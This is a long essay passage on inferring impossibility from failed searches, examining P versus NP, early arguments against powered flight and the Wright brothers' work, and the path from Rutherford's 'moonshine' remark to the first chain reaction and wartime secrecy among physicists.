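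A commenter on the 2006 post objected that decades of research had also failed to find a problem in NP that provably has no fast algorithm, so perhaps no such problem exists. Aaronson answered that 3SAT is a candidate for the hard problem, but that there is no candidate for the fast algorithm. In a later comment on his post *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, he wrote that difficulty in ruling out an algorithm is usually a bad reason for guessing that one exists.

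Proofs that a problem is hard are much more difficult to find than proofs that one is easy. Lance Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity (2018), says that showing a problem to be easy takes a single algorithm, while showing it to be hard means ruling out infinitely many. This cannot be the whole explanation because, as a reader of his 2026 post on the same blog objected, there is a simple proof that no algorithm of any speed can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Another reader replied that it is easier to rule out every algorithm than to rule out only the fast ones. Complexity theorists have partly explained why by proving that certain kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP.

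One such result, the relativization barrier, concerns proofs that work by simulating programs. To show that a problem is hard, a mathematician can go through all the fast programs, simulate each on some input, and define the correct answer as the opposite of the program's output. Suppose that every program can also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of one chosen kind in a single step. The simulation still works, because the simulator can consult the oracle too. So if this kind of argument proved P ≠ NP, it would prove it for every possible oracle. But researchers have found some oracles with which P and NP are equal and others with which they differ, so this kind of argument can prove neither P ≠ NP nor P = NP.

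The natural proofs barrier concerns a different strategy, which starts by finding a property that random functions nearly always have, that easily computed functions never have, and that a computer can test for efficiently. The next step is to show that an NP-complete problem has this property. But most people who believe P ≠ NP also believe that no efficient test can distinguish certain easily computed functions from random ones, and modern ciphers rely on such functions. Testing for the property would distinguish them. If the ciphers are secure, no such property exists, and the strategy fails because some problems really are hard. Aaronson concludes that a proof will have to show that NP-complete problems are hard because they do not look like random functions.

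A third barrier, algebrization, extends the first. Researchers have got past each of the three separately, but few results get past all of them. Researchers also have to explain why 3SAT is hard when close variants are easy. If each condition mentions two statements instead of three, for example, an algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to n. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP, which the New York Times covered. The proof relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3SAT problems, and critics soon noticed that a variant with a known fast algorithm had the same properties.

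The barriers lower e, so the lack of a proof that P ≠ NP is only weak evidence for P = NP. They are not themselves evidence that P ≠ NP, since the oracle results, for instance, hold whether or not P = NP. The evidence for P ≠ NP still has to come from the failure to find a fast algorithm.

### Algorithms that stop just short

By 2014 Aaronson had decided that the failed search for a fast algorithm was not his best argument. He replaced his 2006 post with one that puts the probability that P ≠ NP closer to 99% than to 50%. Its main argument concerns cases where what known algorithms can do falls just short of what researchers have proved to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

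His survey gives the example of 3SAT problems in which every condition mentions exactly three statements. Only one of the eight ways to make those statements true or false breaks the condition, so random guesses satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average. A slightly more careful algorithm guarantees that share. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that P would equal NP if a fast algorithm could guarantee any larger share, even 88%, whenever all the conditions can hold together. The algorithm and the hardness proof use unrelated ideas, yet both give a threshold of exactly 87.5%. Aaronson says that this happens repeatedly, as if an "invisible electric fence" kept the easy problems from the NP-complete ones. Such a fence has to exist if P ≠ NP, but he thinks it is an unexplained coincidence if P = NP.

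The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he firmly believes P ≠ NP, played devil's advocate in a comment on Lipton and Regan's post and suggested how someone who believed P = NP could explain the near misses. The fence might enclose only the polynomial-time algorithms that resemble those we know, and solving 3SAT in polynomial time might require a strange algorithm outside it. In that case, the near misses are strong evidence that known methods are not enough, but weaker evidence that no method would work. The failed search for a fast algorithm has the same limitation. Aaronson finds it implausible that P would split into two such parts.

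### Lipton and Regan's doubts

Lipton is agnostic about P versus NP and points out that mathematicians have guessed wrong before. Borsuk's conjecture held that any shape in n-dimensional space can be cut into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Many leading mathematicians worked on it and proved it in important special cases. After 60 years, Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai disproved it by showing that the number of pieces needed can grow exponentially with the square root of n. Lipton had also tried to prove that a restricted type of computation could not work out which of two options has a majority of votes, but David Barrington then showed that it could do this and much more.

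Kalai, who had helped to refute one of these guesses, was not persuaded. He commented that he knew of no surprise in mathematics even a tenth as large as P = NP would be. Fortnow likewise says that complexity theory has had no surprise as large as the earlier ones since the early 1990s, and that later breakthroughs proved theorems researchers already expected to be true, though the proofs themselves were unexpected. Gowers noticed that Kalai's reply is partly circular, because Lipton claims that P = NP should not count as such a large surprise.

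Lipton also thinks that researchers guess wrong because they stop taking the other possibility seriously. Few people now work on showing that P = NP, and funders do not support it. So, as with unit distances, the recent failure to find a fast algorithm is partly a result of the belief it seems to support. This doesn't apply to the work people did before the 1970s, or to companies, which keep trying to schedule aircraft whatever theorists believe.

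His objection about slow algorithms is stronger. An algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps is polynomial, so it would prove P = NP, but it needs more steps than a 2ⁿ algorithm until n reaches 144, and by then both need more than 10⁴³. Most of the people who looked for algorithms wanted practical ones and had no reason to care about the difference between these two. A reader of the 2006 post made a similar point, and Aaronson agreed that his argument from industry is only evidence against algorithms that people could use. In the 2017 survey, he replies that most of the problems in P that people care about need only linear, quadratic or cubic time, and that when the first algorithm for a problem is slow, later researchers often speed it up.

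Donald Knuth, who has said that he believes P = NP, goes further than Lipton and distinguishes whether an algorithm exists from whether anyone knows it. Mathematicians have proved that fast algorithms exist for some problems without being able to say what those algorithms are. If 3SAT is one of these problems, people could search for centuries without finding its fast algorithm.

Harrow objects that the thousands of searchers were less independent than they look. Their successful algorithms mostly relied on a series of small improvements always leading to the best solution, or on the problem splitting into smaller ones like the branches of a tree. Perhaps there are few other useful ideas, or perhaps researchers keep finding these two because they all learned similar mathematics. Suppose each independent attempt had a 1% chance of finding a fast algorithm for 3SAT if one exists. A thousand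 such attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but if they amounted to only 50 different approaches, the chance would be about 39%.

Aaronson's explanation of why hardness is difficult to prove is also a reason to think d is lower. He writes that there are "amazingly clever ways to avoid brute-force search", as diverse as mathematics itself. In one of his examples, Volker Strassen discovered in the 1960s how to multiply tables of numbers in fewer steps than seemed necessary, much as Karatsuba had done for ordinary multiplication. If clever algorithms are that varied, we can be less sure that researchers have tried the right kind.

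### Could linear programming have looked hard?

Lipton and Regan test Aaronson's reasoning on a problem that turned out to be easy. In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan published the first algorithm for linear programming proved to run in polynomial time. His method also works, at least approximately, for a wider class called semidefinite programs. Lipton remembers many people in the 1970s trying to prove that some problems of this type were NP-hard. He and Regan ask whether someone then could have made a case like Aaronson's that semidefinite programming was not in P.

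They imagine that theorists had already worked out what would follow from a fast algorithm for it. For example, suppose the task is to split a network's points into two groups with as many links between them as possible. The algorithm would guarantee at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, although guaranteeing 94.2% is NP-hard. A theorist in 1978 might have found it odd that such a simple problem should be easy at one percentage and hard at another, and taken this as a sign that the algorithm did not exist.

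A commenter called Sniffnoy replied that Lipton and Regan had drawn the wrong conclusion from Aaronson's method. A gap between what semidefinite programs can do and what is NP-hard suggests that semidefinite programming is not NP-complete, which researchers still believe. It does not suggest that semidefinite programming is outside P. Aaronson agreed, and added that linear programming had never looked hard. An older technique, the simplex method, already solved almost every case quickly, and there were theoretical reasons to doubt that the problem was NP-complete. Regan conceded that the facts might be on Aaronson's side. (The exact version of semidefinite programming was still unsettled in 2014. According to another commenter, Motakuri Ramana, nobody knew whether it was even in NP.)

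The replies seem right to both methodological sceptics and believers only if the simplex method was a better sign than today's 3SAT programs are.

The simplex method rarely failed on the linear programming problems that people cared about, so in 1978 it came close to proving that a fast algorithm existed. Lipton and Regan stress that programs for 3SAT also solve many large practical problems, but these programs still cannot break standard ciphers. The complexity theorist Paul Beame describes them as remarkably successful but brittle, and says that they do badly even on some practical examples known to have short solutions.

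### How confident specialists are

William Gasarch has polled researchers on the question three times, and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, compares the results.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other or no opinion | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

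The share of all respondents who chose P ≠ NP rose from 61% to 88%, mainly because fewer people answered "don't know". The last column shows that opinion hardly changed among those who took a side. Gasarch suspects that the online form he used in 2019 discouraged unusual answers. Respondents were volunteers, and some were not specialists. Among those he knew had thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019, compared with 87% of the rest. Their agreement is not separate evidence, because it rests largely on the same failed searches and near misses.

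Gasarch also asked believers in P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that somebody had settled the question, without saying which way. If algorithms are much easier to find than proofs of hardness, this news should make P = NP more likely. Only 17 of the 89 who answered changed sides, although Gasarch says he would have. Several pointed out that the theorists he named all believe P ≠ NP, so his choice of theorists may partly explain the answers.

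Ryan Williams, who proved one of the field's best-known hardness results, puts the probability that P ≠ NP at only 80%. According to Fortnow, this is partly because there are so few such results compared with new algorithms. That reasoning amounts to a higher value of e. With the first section's figures for a long, open search, an even prior and e at 0.25 give 80% for P ≠ NP, though Williams did not calculate it that way. Fortnow thinks the remaining 20% for P = NP is "nearly 20% too high".

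In June 2026 Fortnow wrote that he does not expect people or machines to settle P versus NP in his lifetime, and that nobody has a viable approach. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, two thirds of respondents expected an answer before 2100. To show how strange an algorithm could be, Fortnow describes one that looks for a group of mutually linked points in a network by comparing certain numbers calculated from the whole network, without searching for the group. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every algorithm like it. The search for algorithms may also have missed a lot, because hardly anybody would think of trying something like this. One reader wondered whether AI might do better at designing algorithms than at finding the proof.

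### What raises the discovery chance

The chance that people would have found the missing method, if it existed, is higher here than for fast multiplication or unit distances, mainly because so much of the work could have produced it. People working on scheduling or chip design were looking for fast algorithms, and a general one would have refuted P ≠ NP whether or not they had heard of the conjecture. Because many of their problems are NP-complete, a fast algorithm for any one of them would have given fast algorithms for the others. They could also have recognised success by running the algorithm, without a proof.

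All of this applies much more to practical algorithms than to slow ones. Suppose someone starts with 50% for P ≠ NP, 25% for a practical algorithm, and 25% for polynomial algorithms that are all too slow to use. Let d be 0.95 for a practical algorithm and 0.4 for a slow one, with u and r at 0.95 for both and e at zero. The failed search cuts the probability of a practical algorithm from 25% to 5%, but that of a slow one only from 25% to 23%, and it raises the probability of P ≠ NP to 72%. To reach Aaronson's 99%, a person has to rely on the near misses or have a reason to think slow algorithms unlikely from the start, such as the record of polynomial algorithms becoming faster after the first one is found.

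## Powered flight: the case against it, 1901 to 1908

By 1901 people had been trying to build flying machines for centuries. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent scientists in the United States, argued that year that they would keep failing until someone discovered a new metal or a new force. Two years later Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew a petrol-powered aeroplane built of wood, cloth and wire. Most people who heard about the flight before 1908 did not believe it.

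### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 and a second article on the subject in the Independent on 22 October 1903. A version of the second article, reprinted in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, concludes that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. Newcomb considered this about as well demonstrated as a physical fact can be.

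Newcomb claimed that flight was impossible with known means, not that it was impossible outright. He did wonder, though, whether it might turn out to be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. He thought that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way of reversing gravity, might make flight possible. According to Today in Science History, he wrote in 1903 that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. The 1906 version of the passage says only that this is "not impossible".

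He argued partly from missing methods. He said it was an almost universal rule that people never solve a problem their predecessors worked on in vain unless they discover something those predecessors had no conception of. He applied the same reasoning to landing. An aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, so he asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints this passage of the 1903 article. He inferred that the problem was insurmountable because everyone had failed to solve it, and because the inventor Hiram Maxim, whose machine had lifted off its rails in a test, had apparently not followed up the experiment.

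### The scaling argument

Newcomb also argued from geometry, which did not depend on anyone's failures. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. He imagined a machine that could carry a button and was small enough to fit in a watch-case, and doubted that any enlargement of it could carry a man.

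Newcomb's arithmetic is right, but it leaves out speed. Lift grows with the square of a wing's speed, so the doubled machine can carry its weight by flying about 41% faster. A hypothetical model might weigh 1 kg and fly at 5 metres per second. Enlarged eight times in every dimension, it would weigh 512 kg and have to fly at 14 metres per second, or 32 miles an hour. If the drag is a sixth of the weight, it would need about 16 horsepower before propeller losses. Each kilogram would need 2.8 times as much power as in the model, so Newcomb was right that size is a disadvantage, but a car engine could produce 16 horsepower. The Wrights' 1905 machine was similar. Accounts from the time, which *Wilbur Wright (in France)* (2017) summarises, give it a weight of about 420 kg, a speed of about 37 miles an hour and an engine of between 12 and 21 horsepower.

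Newcomb knew that speed mattered. He wrote that a plane ten feet square could bear a man at a few hundred feet per second, which is why he worried about stopping. The Wrights used much larger wings and flew at about 55 feet per second. Newcomb also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that an inventor could avoid the scaling law by changing the design, in effect combining many small machines instead of enlarging one. He never calculated how large a single machine could be. There is a limit, because doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies the load by eight but the cross-section of its supports by only four.

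His demand for a new metal was also less severe than it sounds. In 1901 he thought people might hope to fly if a metal could be made into a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton, and was also strong enough for a light, powerful engine. Such a sheet could weigh up to 2.5 kg per square metre. The glider that the Wrights flew that summer weighed about 1.65 kg per square metre of wing, frame included. Struts and wires held its cloth wings in shape, so the cloth did not need to be stiff.

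### Langley's failures

The 1903 article came two weeks after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed in public to fly a full-sized machine. He tried to launch it from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October, with his assistant Charles Manly on board, and it fell into the river. A second attempt on 8 December ended the same way. Langley had flown unmanned steam-driven models in 1896, and these were already far larger than the insect-carrying machine Newcomb expected to come first.

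The New York Times mocked the first attempt in an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, published 69 days before the Wrights flew. Because birds had taken a very long time to evolve usable wings, the editorial estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years (quoted in IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*). The figure was partly a joke, but the editorial also mentioned the relation between weight and strength in materials, which was close to Newcomb's objection.

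Langley's failures were weak evidence that a machine built from known materials could not fly. Both times the machine came down at launch, so nobody learned how it would have behaved in the air.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

For a while Wilbur Wright was pessimistic too. Writers often quote him as telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has used the remark to argue that people can be close to success without knowing it. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* attributes it to a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, when Wilbur accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. In that version he speaks of his "inability as a prophet", while Quotewise has "impotence", perhaps because somebody translated the speech or took it down by ear.

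Wilbur also wrote an account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, in which he says he predicted that men would fly some day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. He does not mention fifty years there. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. These later recollections all agree that Wilbur gave up hope of early success in 1901, but they are poor evidence for any particular number.

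Wilbur's forecast was about how long flight would take, and he based it on his own experiments. The brothers' 1901 glider had flown 389 feet, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who followed flying experiments closely, told them nobody had done better. But its wings produced much less lift than they had calculated from the published tables, and the controls sometimes had no effect. Wilbur compared their progress with what remained to be done and concluded that they had failed. He could not know that a few months' work would remove the main obstacle.

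### What changed by December 1903

The brothers had designed their wings using the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, and Smeaton's coefficient, an eighteenth-century figure for the pressure of moving air that was roughly 50% too high. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and measured the lift of miniature wings on a balance made from bicycle-spoke wire and hacksaw blades. By Christmas they had tested more than 200 shapes and compiled their own tables. They found, for example, that long, narrow wings were more efficient than short, broad ones, and that the deeply curved wings other designers favoured were inefficient.

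They also worked out how to steer. A pilot has to control whether the nose points up or down, how the wings tilt, and which way the machine turns. In a letter of May 1900 reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur told Chanute that buzzards seemed to right themselves by twisting their wing tips. The brothers built gliders whose wings twisted in a similar way, with a movable surface in front to control the nose. In 1901 they found that the wing they had twisted to a steeper angle sometimes sank instead of rising, because the extra drag slowed it. They corrected this in 1902 by adding a vertical tail and then making it a movable rudder.

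Most earlier designers had tried to make machines that balanced themselves. According to the Wright brothers' account, *Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, almost every prominent flying machine had used the same basic arrangement, which restored balance in calm air but upset it in wind. The long record of failure that Newcomb relied on therefore contained fewer separate attempts than it seemed to. Few experimenters had much practice either. The brothers calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Although the problem was ancient, these efforts had a low chance of finding a method that worked.

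The Wrights treated each propeller blade as a wing moving in a circle and shaped it using their wind-tunnel results. This gave them an advantage that lasted for years. Le Matin reported in August 1908 that French aviators wanted 50-horsepower engines, while Wilbur flew with 25 horsepower and propellers that turned less than half as fast.

The engine mattered less than people supposed. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine gave about 12 horsepower, and they never tried very hard to save weight. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch reported that their 1905 engine weighed over ten pounds per horsepower, when the lightest aeronautical engine weighed 2.2. They told L'Aérophile that engines designed fifty years earlier would have served. That may be an exaggeration, but suitable petrol engines existed when Newcomb wrote. A 1904 survey by Chanute, reproduced by Today in Science History, says that Alberto Santos-Dumont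 won a prize in 1901 with a petrol-driven airship. Newcomb discussed steam engines and electric batteries, but not petrol engines.

The brothers flew four times near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903, and made much longer flights near Dayton in 1905.

| Flight | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1903, first | 120 ft (37 m) | 12 seconds |
| 17 December 1903, second | about 175 ft (53 m) | 12 seconds |
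| 17 December 1903, third | about 200 ft (61 m) | 15 seconds |
| 17 December 1903, fourth | 852 ft (260 m) | 59 seconds |
| 26 September 1905 | 17.96 km | 18 min 9 s |
| 29 September 1905 | 19.57 km | 19 min 55 s |
| 5 October 1905 | 38 km | 38 min |

American Heritage gives the length of the fourth flight as over half a mile, which is the distance through the air. The machine flew into a wind of about 20 miles an hour, so it covered much less ground.

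Newcomb had written about flying long distances, so the flights of 1903 did not strictly refute him, but those of 1905 did. The Wrights' aeroplane used only substances, types of machine and forces that were known when he wrote. He had said flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention", meaning something like a new force of nature. The brothers' main discoveries were better measurements of how air acts on wings and a way to keep a machine balanced.

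### What birds could show

In a 1909 deposition, Wilbur Wright said that he and his brother came to believe in human flight because thousands of very different creatures flew every day. Simon Newcomb had already rejected this argument, writing that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". He argued that a man is heavier than any flying bird, that a machine has to carry him as dead weight, and that no engine could match the flexibility of muscle.

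Newcomb was right that birds did not prove that a machine could fly, but they were strong evidence against the claim that flight was impossible outright. The variety of flying animals made it less likely that flight depended on some special property of feathers or of one kind of wing. Soaring birds such as buzzards stay up without flapping, which showed that flight need not take much power. But none of these animals could show whether wood and cloth were strong enough for a flying machine.

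Gliders were much closer to what was needed. Lilienthal had carried his own weight on wings he built himself, so known materials could support a man in the air. A glider also shows how much thrust level flight requires. If it holds a steady speed down a slope of one in six, it needs a thrust of about a sixth of its weight to fly level at that speed. The Wrights' first glider gained speed down such a slope in 1900, so its drag was less than a sixth of its weight. Anyone who knew this could have estimated how powerful an engine a full-sized machine needed. Newcomb discussed neither Lilienthal nor gliding.

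### The missing reporters

The Wrights stopped flying in October 1905 and did not start again until 1908. On 13 January 1906 Scientific American published *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, which cast doubt on the long flights the brothers had described in a letter to a French army officer. The magazine asked whether anyone could believe that such flights had taken place near a fairly large town without American reporters finding out, since a reporter "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face".

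This is an inference from silence. If the flights took place, a method had been found, so d is 1. The chance of silence then depends only on u, here the chance that the news would have got into print, and r, the chance that the editors would then have seen it. If both were 0.95, silence would lower the probability that the flights took place from 50% to about 9%. The article assumed something like this.

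The Wrights had good reason to avoid publicity, because they had no patent yet and hoped to sell the machine to a government. A visitor Orville showed round in December 1905 wrote that the brothers flew when no tram was passing the field. When a witness named Foust talked about the flight of 5 October, people with cameras crowded the field the next day, and the Wrights ended their trials for the year.

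Fred Kelly argues in *They Wouldn't Believe* that the brothers were not really secretive and that people did not believe them. That would also lower u, because an editor who thinks flight is impossible will not print a report of it. Wilbur recalled that people used flying as their standard example of something that could not be done. If Kelly is right, the belief that flight was impossible partly caused the silence that seemed to support it, as with the unit distance conjecture.

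The press had not been completely silent, either. Scientific American reported the Kitty Hawk flights nine days later, and in June 1904 it mentioned them again, along with a trial near Dayton held in "great secrecy". The notes to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (1905) describe an article by Gilson Gardner, which Chanute had seen by November 1905, saying that the brothers had mastered the air in 1903. None of these reports covered the long flights of autumn 1905, but they show that the editors could overlook relevant news even in their own magazine. If u was 0.3 and r was 0.5, which are only guesses, the silence would lower a 50% prior to 46%.

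The January article had other reasons for doubt. Langley had failed, which properly affects the prior rather than the argument from silence. It also seemed odd that the brothers had offered their machine to France before their own country. (They had in fact approached the US War Department in January 1905, without success.)

The editors then sent questions to 17 witnesses whom the Wrights had named, and received 11 replies. *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, published in April 1906, accepted the flights as real. That December, Scientific American ran a feature called "Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane".

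Europeans who checked reached the same conclusion. Robert Coquelle, a French reporter, went to Dayton in December 1905, spoke to witnesses and returned convinced. L'Aérophile accepted the flights in its next issue, but a leading German aeronautical journal called them an American bluff, and most French aviators remained doubtful. On 8 August 1908 Ernest Archdeacon, a prominent member of the Aéro-Club, sat in the grandstand of a racecourse near Le Mans and, according to Dayton History Books, explained to those around him what was wrong with the design of Wilbur's machine. Wilbur then flew two circuits in one minute and 45 seconds, and the doubts in France ended within days. In September, however, Newcomb published an article disputing the general idea that flying had made very great practical progress, according to *The Limits of Flight* (1908) in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion.

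## The nuclear chain reaction and the withheld papers, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. During those years, physicists who had published freely began to withhold their results, and by 1942 nobody could learn from the journals what the best-informed people knew.

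### What Rutherford ruled out

Rutherford's claim, like Newcomb's about flight, appears in weaker and stronger versions. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) has him dismissing the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which says only that it was impossible with known means. The report in The Times, reprinted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), omits this qualification. The Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reported in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. A footnote in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes a biography in which Rutherford says that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use, which comes close to saying that atomic power was impossible outright.

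He had good evidence for the first. Physicists had known for thirty years that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. According to Badash and colleagues, each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy suited to single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

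This limit was measured, so it did not depend on how many people had looked for a method, but it applied to only one kind of method. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, which is one reason why so few protons hit. In the same year James Chadwick, also at Rutherford's laboratory, identified the neutron, which has no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. In a 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way of producing slow ones using little energy. Niels Bohr was more pessimistic that month and thought that the goal of releasing nuclear energy for practical use seemed to recede as physicists learned more.

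### Szilard's search for an element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He recalled realizing, as he crossed Southampton Row, that some element might emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. A large enough piece of such an element could then sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus supplies the neutrons that split the next. Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply, because experimenters would not have to supply energy for every projectile.

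Szilard had no element that behaved like this. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested that the nucleus had enough energy to break apart and release a neutron. The beryllium nucleus is stable, and he was misled by an incorrect published mass for helium. He then wanted to pay somebody to test all 92 elements, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. Szilard later investigated indium, which did not work either. On 21 December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent on the chain reaction that he had assigned to it, because he could not make the process work.

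That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is a little over half as heavy as uranium, so the uranium nucleus must have broken into two large pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out how this could happen, and Frisch named the process fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

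Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded it with neutrons and thought they were making new, heavier elements. Between 1935 and 1938 chemists tried to identify as many as 16 radioactive products of such experiments. Szilard had named uranium and thorium in his first patent application, in 1934, as elements with energy to release. Some of the results that pointed to fission were therefore in print, but nobody had understood them.

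Hardly anyone was looking for a chain reaction, either. Lev Landau in the Soviet Union and John Dunning in New York had considered one, but the historian Spencer Weart says in *Scientists with a secret* that only Szilard concentrated on the problem in those years. Szilard's failures with beryllium and indium were very weak evidence about the other 90 elements. If the discovery chance, d, was 0.1, these failures should have lowered a 50% prior only to about 47%.

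### Keeping a chain reaction going

Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, but fission can be a source of power only if each one causes, on average, at least one more. If it causes exactly one, the reaction continues at a steady rate. If it causes two, the number doubles at every step, reaching about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty, as the physicist Edward Teller explains in an interview on Web of Stories. If it causes only 0.9, a thousand fissions fall to about five after fifty steps.

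A uranium nucleus emits about 2.5 neutrons when it splits, so a chain reaction can continue even if three in every five are lost. Some neutrons escape through the surface, though a larger pile loses a smaller share this way. Impurities absorb others, and the uranium absorbs many without splitting. Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the element with different masses. Of this, 0.7% is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting.

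Neutrons leave a fission at high speed, so in a block of natural uranium, uranium-238 captures most of them before they are slow enough to be useful. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons down by colliding with them. The reactor works better if the uranium sits in separate lumps, because many neutrons then slow down in the moderator, away from the uranium-238.

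The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons. Fermi and Szilard thought ordinary water would work until George Placzek pointed out their mistake in 1939. Water absorbs too many neutrons, and using less of it would make the uranium absorb more. The main alternatives were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier and much rarer kind of hydrogen.

These requirements also explain why two physicists were wrong to argue from absence. Rutherford assured a friend that if atoms could disintegrate on a large scale, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". When a colleague suggested a chain reaction in 1939, Frisch concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that fission could not release enough neutrons for one. But the deposits did not contain purified uranium arranged with graphite, so their survival showed only that uranium does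 not explode in the conditions found there.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Fermi had moved to Columbia University in New York by January 1939. He gave the best-known estimate of the odds of a chain reaction, which Szilard recalled some twenty years later. Szilard had asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that work on fission should be secret, because fission was likely to emit neutrons, which might make a bomb possible. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" The two men went to ask him why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission emitted neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

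Later versions alter the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, says that Rabi asked Fermi whether chain reactions were real and that Fermi reconsidered. In Szilard's version, Fermi was responding to a request for secrecy, and their disagreement continued throughout. Other writers say Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction was impossible, which is arithmetically equivalent to the original figure but makes a quick guess sound like a considered verdict.

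Fermi was guessing at a number nobody had measured, so he based his estimate little on failed attempts. It is unclear whether his ten per cent referred to the release of neutrons or to the whole chain reaction. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group soon confirmed the result with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

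Progress then almost stopped. In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite was promising, but a graphite manufacturer would not lend him about $2,000 worth. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States did any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. A forecaster who had watched only the published results could not have told whether the pause was due to a lack of ideas.

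With government money, Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite, first at Columbia and then in Chicago. On 2 December 1942, one of them sustained a chain reaction. Anderson, who helped build the pile, says Szilard had invented the idea of a chain reaction eight years earlier. According to a recollection transcribed by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard told Fermi afterwards that the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

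Rutherford was right about what could be done with the means and knowledge of 1933. Uranium, graphite and neutrons were all available that year, but nobody knew about fission. If he also believed that physicists would probably never succeed, his measurements of protons were little evidence for that.

### How physicists stopped publishing

Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how the secrecy began. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and suggested that physicists might have to withhold results on neutrons from fission. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Joliot did not reply. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy.

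In mid-March, just after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia groups sent their papers to the Physical Review and asked the editor to hold them. But Joliot's group had already published its own discovery of the neutrons in Nature. Szilard and his friends still hoped to protect the next result, the number of neutrons per fission. On 31 March they proposed by telegram that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but delay printing and share the manuscripts among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and Bohr agreed, though Bohr doubted the plan would work.

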